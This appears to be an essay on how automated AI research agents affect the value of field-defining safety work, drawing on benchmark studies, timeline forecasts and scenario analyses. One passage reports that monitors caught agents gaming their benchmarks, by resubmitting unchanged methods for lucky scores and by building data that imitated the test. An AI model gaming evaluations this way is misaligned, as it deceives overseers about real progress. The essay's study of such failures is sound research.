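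A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, so they had to improve on every benchmark. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 0% of the gap on three benchmarks would have an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero. The evaluation also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general ability.

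The share of the gap closed by the best methods ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. To check that the agents had not just learned to pass particular tests, Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark per failure from them. The leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly to conversations in which another AI system tried to provoke the failure. However, the models were small. The one used for reward hacking had about 2 billion parameters, so the 96% is weak evidence about reward hacking in the most advanced systems.

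For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a training method. Each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They produced 30 ideas covering seven failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues didn't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts.

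A more even test of human guidance compared 30 runs that started from one of the human ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well, so on these tasks an expert's opinion about which method to try first had no detectable benefit.

The human contribution that did matter came earlier, when people decided that these behaviours were failures, named them and built tests for them. Chen and colleagues chose the ten failures partly because benchmarks existed, and contrasted them with problems that are hard to score, such as scalable oversight. Amodei and colleagues had listed both reward hacking and scalable oversight in 2016, but ten years later the agents in this study worked on reward hacking and not on scalable oversight. Somebody had to make a problem measurable, as well as name it, before it attracted the agents' labour.

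An earlier study by researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme fits this pattern. They had AI agents work on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model trains a stronger one. This is a testable stand-in for people overseeing systems smarter than themselves, a problem researchers had mostly discussed in theory.

Chen and colleagues were testing whether automation was feasible, so their choice of tasks doesn't show how an AI company would divide its agents among problems. Researchers outside the early safety field did much of the work on social bias, privacy and hallucination, so that field deserves only part of the credit for the benchmarks.

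### What the agents inherited

The agents also took most of their methods from the literature. The study's earlier version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reports that 98% of their methods for sycophancy followed one published approach, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% trained the model on preferred and rejected answers, mostly by direct preference optimisation, a descendant of RLHF. In a single trial on sycophancy, removing the literature survey cut the share of the gap closed from 29% to 21%.

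The agents could depart from the common approach in response to better scores or a novelty requirement. For two of the failures, they switched to a different kind of training once it scored better. In two further runs, Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that another AI model judged sufficiently novel. The winning methods scored at least as well as before on the benchmarks, and the judge rated them more novel than the human ideas. In the simulated conversations, however, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

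Inherited measures are harder to escape because the agents' whole task is to raise their scores on them. When the agents optimised against only one benchmark, their gains did not carry over to other tests. The monitors also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score through random variation, and in ten it built training data that imitated the benchmark. A weakness in an early benchmark may therefore matter more when thousands of agents optimise against it than when a few dozen researchers use it.

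### Tests of research judgement

Research involves more than fixing failures that already have a score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can recognise a good proposal for safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points.

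The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would do so 77% of the time. With so few pairs, each model's figure is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, and almost all the models did little better than they might have by guessing. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

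People also find it hard to judge proposals. Baig and colleagues report that agreement between researchers was only 53% before discussion. Discussing the proposals and keeping only judgments made with strong confidence raised it to 68%, and dropping close calls raised it further. The benchmark therefore measures agreement with experts on the clearest cases. Nobody has carried out all the proposals to find out which were better, so a model that disagreed with the experts might occasionally have been right.

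Models did much better when they could run experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research, one of which was to make a model resist adversarial prompts. The model being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip. The baseline for each problem was the best attempt by 24 human experts working under the same conditions.

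A model's multiplier measures how much less computing it needs than an expert to reach the same result. A model that needs 20 hours of computing to match what took the expert 40 has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts'. Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months.

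Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the score on four problems and told the models only that one existed. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. Neither drop was statistically significant, and the experts had not faced the harder version, which put the models at a disadvantage in the comparison. A drop still makes sense, because a researcher without a score must first decide what counts as success.

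Models did less well on complete pieces of professional work. The research group Epoch AI tests them on tasks from its own work, including planning research projects. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that, in Epoch's November 2026 results, none of six models met the standard it expects of its employees. In research tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. But the scores are rising quickly. Anthropic's best model averaged 65% in *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026), and its successor reached about 82% in November.

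*IdeaTaste* (2026) looked only at ideas. Six models read the literature of four research areas up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the study compared with the papers that people in those areas published in 2026. The models took up the same tasks and methods as the human researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. Experts who reviewed proposals without knowing who had written them gave the lowest ratings to the AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper. This is evidence against the explanation that the models had found good ideas that people missed.

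### Why these results can all be true

Jaffe and Sherburn divide research taste into picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting results, but tested only the last two. The other studies differ in how much people decided before the model began. In the August study, people supplied the problem, the benchmarks and the rules. In the main TasteVal test, they supplied the problem and the score. The models did best in these two settings, where they could try something, see a score and try again. In the TASTE test, a model had to judge which of two plans was better and could not try either.

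Feedback can make up for a lot of poor judgement. An agent that is no better than chance at picking promising methods can still find a good one if it tries 150 and keeps the best, as long as the score is reliable. It cannot do this with research agendas, where one attempt may take a year and nobody agrees on how to score the result. The better models on TasteVal needed less compute than the best experts, so they were doing more than trying things at random, but their skill depended on frequent and reliable feedback.

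The models' lack of invention is weaker evidence against them than it looks. Jaffe and Sherburn found no component new to the literature in the 540 final model submissions they labelled. The human experts' submissions contained none either. Of these, 72% combined existing methods, 20% followed known recipes and 8% modified a known component. Recombining existing ideas may be the sensible strategy when the score is clear and time is limited, so the test cannot show whether models would invent a new concept if a problem required one.

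### The case that human work now sets the terms

If AI agents do well on problems that people have already defined and poorly on those they haven't, defining problems may now be more valuable than ever. A person who turns a vague worry into a good set of tests can direct thousands of agent-years of work to it.

Carlsmith sorts research by how people check it. In some work, such as improving a benchmark score, they can see whether a number went up. In ordinary science, they ask whether an experiment was sound and whether a theory's predictions came true. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or predicting the long-term future, they can do little except think about the argument, and Carlsmith considers the record of progress there much weaker. Work is easier to automate when people can tell good output from bad, so he expects conceptual research to be the hardest part of alignment research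 to automate.

Much field-defining work is conceptual when it first appears. Nobody could have evaluated *Concrete Problems* by experiment in 2016, although people could later run experiments on the problems it described. A researcher who wants the multiplier from automated labour therefore needs to turn conceptual problems into ones whose answers people can check. This resembles Dai's advice to make illegible problems legible, except that agents need a test as well as an explanation.

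Carlsmith also points out that alignment is a young field with few examples of good work and few experts who can give feedback on it. Companies need those examples and that feedback to train AI systems to do the research. Early researchers could influence the later effort by supplying training examples, even if no one instructs an AI agent to work on their list of problems.

A new nonprofit, Sequent, is founded on a similar view. Its founders come from the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute and from the research group Timaeus. They include Geoffrey Irving, the Institute's chief scientist, who started OpenAI's first larger RLHF team. They aim to have 40–80 staff within two years and to raise an initial $100–150 million, much of it for automated research.

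Sequent's founders want to use theory to help filter the results of AI agents, which can produce far more than people can read. Some of these results will only look like progress. Experiments rule out claims that fail in practice, and proofs, even about simplified models, rule out those that could not hold in principle. A result that passes both tests is more trustworthy, so people can let more agents run without checking each one. The founders write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", but they accept that their proofs will concern toy models, so further experiments could always add confidence.

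They observe that the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions. An agent that proves theorems well still needs someone to choose theorems that bear on safety. Sequent plans to have experienced researchers make these choices often and to collect the data, so that models can gradually learn to make them. Its founders are not confident that this will work in time, partly because mistakes in research taste are hard to catch.

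If people set the terms, they can set them badly. The founders believe that most safety research at the AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches. If those companies also run most of the agents, automation could multiply the effort behind each approach without adding any new ones.

### The case that AI will redo the early work

The argument for the opposite conclusion starts from Carlsmith's hope for an "alignment MVP" (short for "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that does the job). This would be an AI system that safely does every kind of alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Such a system could write its own problem lists and tests. Work that took the early field ten years might take the system a few weeks, and people would have little reason to prefer the early field's version.

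Some evidence points this way. Human ideas did not help the agents in the August study. Chen and colleagues also had an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 choose training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In around 60 hours, the agent closed 65% of the safety gap on the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. This covers only ten failures, but it suggests AI can quickly replace a good deal of skilled human work. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap in judgement too. Fable 5 already agreed with the experts 69% of the time when the two proposals answered different questions.

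How much early influence survives depends on how readily agents would reinvent the early ideas. Rates from other sciences suggested that people might rediscover an idea about once in every 4,000 researcher-years. Suppose that 10,000 agent-years of work begin while the problem list from the steering example is still in use, and that an agent-year is worth as much as a researcher-year. If agents have new ideas at r times the human rate, the average number of agent-years before one of them reinvents the list, out of the 10,000, is

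(4,000 / r) × (1 − e^(−10,000 × r / 4,000)).

The table assumes, as before, that the list redirects 5% of the labour, that each redirected year gains 0.5, and that writing the list took five researcher-years.

| Agents' rate of reinvention compared with people's | Agent-years before reinvention | Added to the list's multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as high | 400 | 2 |
| The same | 3,670 | 18 |
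| A tenth | 8,850 | 44 |
| A hundredth | 9,880 | 49 |

If agents have new ideas as often as people do, the early list still adds a good deal, but the benefit lasts only a few months if the 10,000 agent-years take place within a single year. If agents have new ideas ten times as often as people do, the list adds little. If an agent-year is worth a tenth of a researcher-year, every figure in the last column falls by a factor of ten.

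The current evidence supports the lower rows, since models rarely reached the concrete approaches that human researchers went on to pursue. But *IdeaTaste* is only one study, and new models appear every few months, so a performance gap in 2026 is poor evidence about the systems that will do most of the work if that work happens in 2029.

Even very inventive agents may not replace everything they inherit. They can replace an early training method as soon as another scores better, as the August agents did. Replacing a measure is harder because someone has to judge whether the new one is better, and no score can settle that. Until people trust AI systems to make that judgment, people will make it themselves, using ideas about safety they learned largely from the early field. On this reasoning, early standards should keep their influence longer than early methods.

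Researchers choosing what to work on face much less competition, at least for now, if they spend a year finding out whether a public benchmark measures the right thing than if they spend it improving a training method against that benchmark. In the second case, they are competing with agents that cost $4 an hour.

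## Time left: when field-defining work beats direct work

Spending a year checking a benchmark is useful only if other people, or their AI agents, have time to use the corrected version, whereas improving a training method is useful straight away. The choice between them depends on how long the field has before it needs solutions, and forecasters disagree about that by decades.

### How long a problem list takes to pay off

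In the steering example, five people spend a year on a problem list that redirects five others. Under full copying, the multiplier depends on the time between publication and the deadline.

| Years from publication to deadline | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 19 |

The list matches five researcher-years of direct work about 20 months after publication. With a year for writing, a list begun in December 2026 would reach that point in about August 2029.

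A simple rule comes close to this figure:

years to break even ≈ researcher-years spent / (people moved × gain per researcher-year)

Without growth or copying, the break-even point is 5 / (5 × 0.5), or two years. Growth and copying have little effect so early, and shorten it to 20 months. If the field grows by 40% a year instead of 25%, the break-even point comes after 18 months, and if nobody copies the people who moved, it comes after 24 months. The copying share has a large effect on the ten-year multiplier but almost none on the break-even point.

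The gain matters more. If it is 0.25 instead of 0.5, the list takes 34 months to break even, and if it is 1, the list takes 11. People may also need a year to finish their current projects before they move, which would push the break-even point to 28 months. If only one list in ten attracts a following, the average list takes about seven and a half years to break even.

Nobody knows the deadline, so a researcher has to average over several possible ones. Suppose it is equally likely to fall one year or ten years after publication. The plain average of the two multipliers is 9.6, but this overstates the list's value. If the field has always grown by 25% a year, it will have done about 560 researcher-years of work by the early deadline and 4,200 by the late one. Under logarithmic returns, a year of direct work is then worth about seven times as much in the early case, the same effect that favoured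 AI-soon work in Cotton-Barratt's fixed-effort model. Allowing for this lowers the multiplier to 2.7. The list is still worth more than direct work unless the chance of the early deadline is above about 84%.

### Forecasts in late 2026

Some forecasters are now close to that level of confidence. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, reported that its forecasts had moved only slightly earlier. Its most bullish forecaster, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, gave even odds of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. With AI at roughly that level, a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human team working without AI. By November all the project's forecasters expected it in 2027 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). The main reason was an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures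 what AI systems can do, that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI.

If they are right, a list begun in December 2026 would appear at about the time people stopped doing most of the research. It could still help AI agents, but the human newcomers in the steering example would never enter the field.

A forecast that moved this far in three months could move again. In August, even the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several people who shortened their forecasts after METR's report and many who remain sceptical. But in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress than occurred. The main exception was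 the leaders of AI companies, who expected only slightly faster progress than occurred.

The 2027 forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. In July the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). With that delay, a problem list published at the end of 2027 would have 12 years to influence research and a multiplier of about 30. This gives people who value field-defining work another reason to want a slowdown.

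Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, argues that most non-technical people in AI safety are following plans that are unlikely to produce results within 6–12 months. He wants them to push for a pause or much slower development, mainly by persuading AI companies and lobbying the state of California. This is direct work, but if it succeeded, slower projects would have more time.

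### Forethought's three scenarios

In January 2026, well before these forecasts, Forethought compared three scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. In the 2027 scenario the world looks much as it does now, with an American company in the lead and no binding international agreements. By 2035 AI has spent a decade spreading through the economy, and China may have taken the lead. By 2045 the two countries are about equally likely to lead, and safety researchers have had 20 more years to learn, although they may struggle to spend their money well.

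Forethought uses "leverage" for the expected impact of a strategy if a given scenario happens, and keeps it separate from the scenario's probability. It considers two kinds of work:

leverage of preventing AI takeover = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future if there is no takeover

leverage of improving the future in other ways = improvement in that value × chance of avoiding takeover

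Neglect is one reason to concentrate on the 2027 scenario. Another is that the risk of AI takeover is higher in it. Safety researchers also have close ties to the leading companies now, and would lose influence if governments or Chinese developers replaced those companies at the frontier. In favor of later scenarios, a later date probably means slower progress after automation and more time for resources to grow. Safety researchers would then have longer to hire AI systems for the most important projects.

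Two contributors separately estimated how likely a very good outcome was in the 2027, 2035 and 2045 scenarios if there was no takeover. One rated it 29% more likely in 2035 than in 2027 and 93% more likely than in 2045, and the other's figures were 54% and 58%. An early date raises the risk that a few people seize power, and a late one gives authoritarian governments more influence. Using the 54% figure, someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should concentrate on 2027 only if they could cut it by more than about 1.5 points there.

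Experienced people who can start immediately may well meet that threshold. Funders probably would not, because new projects can't absorb tens of billions of dollars in a year or two. For people trying to improve the future in other ways, Forethought tentatively suggests planning for 2045. Field-defining work, like funding, needs time to have an effect. Forethought lists creating new research agendas and training new researchers among the things that are easier with more time, and it rates outreach to students much lower if the date is 2027.

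This rough note calls several of its inputs "illegible guesses", and its contributors say they might have ranked the scenarios differently on another day. Forecasts of each scenario's likelihood have also changed a lot since January. In March, Kokotajlo gave a 27% chance that AI would match top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks by 2028. In November, he and his colleagues put the chance of something very similar before 2028 at 35–65%. A change of that size can easily outweigh a 30–50% difference in leverage.

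### Acting without a date

In March 2026, Ord argued in *Broad Timelines* that most people should not pick either a short or a long date, because experts disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range, and most of their own forecasts are wide. His median date for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years away. He defined transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the pace of science and technology. In an August interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, he kept the median but said he could not rule out its arrival in the next nine months.

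Ord rejects waiting until the date becomes clearer, because that probably won't happen until events are under way, when only crude responses remain. He recommends that governments, academics and civil society prepare more for an early date than its probability alone would justify. He suspects that people already working on AI risk lean so far toward early dates that they may neglect slower projects, such as founding a research field, doing foundational research or training students. About ten years ago, when Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field of "AI governance", Ord did not know what he meant by the term. The field now has hundreds of practitioners.

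Ord uses the example of writing a book to show that uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive can matter little. A book takes about five years to have a real effect, and he sees a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within that time, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. It is still the best choice if it would otherwise be worth more than 1.25 times the best quick alternative. If the chance of transformative AI within five years were 70%, the book would have to be worth more than 3.3 times the alternative, and at 90%, more than ten times. Ord notes that a person's best option is often several times better than the second best. His conclusion therefore holds under forecasts considerably shorter than his own, but not under the shortest ones.

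He also accepts that AI safety and governance are more neglected now than they will be later, which makes direct work more valuable today. In some cases, this gain is larger than the value a slow project loses from the risk of arriving too late. Overall, he guesses that if an option that takes 5 to 10 years to produce results looked best before considering AI timelines, it remains best about half the time.

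The world will also be less familiar at a later date. By 2035 the leading companies, the governments in power and the core technology of AI may all have changed. Ord therefore advises people who plan for later dates to rely less on present details. For field-defining work, that favours a well-posed question or a group of trained people over a benchmark designed for current chatbots.

His advice is easier to follow because it mainly concerns the whole portfolio of work. Individuals don't have to divide their own time between preparing for 2027 and preparing for 2040. Someone who can help control the first automated researchers this month can do that, while someone whose only excellent option takes five years can continue with it.

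### Small subfields in a larger field

AI safety as a whole is no longer tiny. If the 1,100 people counted in 2025 have increased by 25%, there are now almost 1,400. For comparison, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives a rough figure of 3,000 researchers for the Human Genome Project. Getting 5% of the field to change what they work on now means persuading about 70 people, which few problem lists could do.

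Some subjects in or close to AI safety still have only a few dozen people working on them. One is digital minds, the study of whether AI systems could be conscious or have interests of their own, and how people should treat them if so. It is on the edge of AI safety because the harm it is concerned with would fall on the AI systems. According to *Digital Minds in 2025*, about 30 key thinkers on the subject met at a workshop in Berkeley early that year. Three funders, including Longview Philanthropy, also began paying for research fellowships and for people to move into the subject full-time. Only two of the safety papers accepted at the leading machine-learning conferences since 2019 are about AI welfare.

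If a problem list moved five of those 30 people, it would still take about 20 months to break even at 25% annual growth, because the steering example moved the same number. But a small subfield can grow much faster. If it doubled every year for three years, to 240 people, the list's multiplier would be about 5 by then, compared with 2 at the slower rate. The new fellowships are a sign of growth, but they don't show that the fellows will adopt the early ideas. It is also hard to judge whether the list would steer people in the right direction, because nobody has a test that would settle whether an AI system is conscious.

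### Four options for one researcher

The table compares what a researcher could do in December 2026.

| Option | Premise that carries the case | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Define a new subfield | Newcomers will adopt its first ideas | Newcomers use its vocabulary but choose the same projects as before |
| Recruit | A larger effort can still form in time | Recruits wait months for a mentor, or similar people join without being recruited |
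| Do direct work on a known problem | Nobody else would soon do it | AI agents reach the same result within weeks |
| Wait | Continuity will fail, so early work won't fit the later problem | Early concepts remain useful in new systems, as reward hacking has |

In the steering example, defining a subfield takes about three years, including the year of writing. Field-defining work can have an effect much sooner if only a few people have to adopt the result. METR's report changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts within days. A good method for measuring how much AI research is automated, or what companies use their computing power for, could help a handful of regulators and companies agree on a pause. Jurkovic recommends that technical researchers outside the companies work on this kind of measurement, which is both direct and field-defining work.

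Recruiting makes up for the time spent on it sooner than writing a problem list does. Suppose an organiser spends a month recruiting someone who then trains for a year, taking up a fifth of a mentor's time. The organiser and mentor spend about 3.4 months in total, and the recruit's own work makes up for this a little over 15 months after joining. That is still too late for most of the 2027 forecasts, so Bergal's case for recruitment also depends on the date.

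Direct work is the safest choice for someone who trusts those forecasts, if they choose the problem carefully. An alignment failure that can be scored reliably is a poor choice, because agents can already work on it cheaply. Investigating an incident inside a company, or persuading its managers to spend more on safety, is much harder to hand over to agents.

Waiting two years to publish the problem list does little harm if the deadline is ten years away. If the deadline is three years away, the same delay lowers the multiplier from 2.1 to 0.9, which is worse than direct work. Waiting makes more sense for funders than for researchers, since a funder can invest the money and later pay for AI workers, which Forethought expects to be far easier to scale up than human staff. A researcher can't save up working years, although a year spent learning a useful skill comes close.
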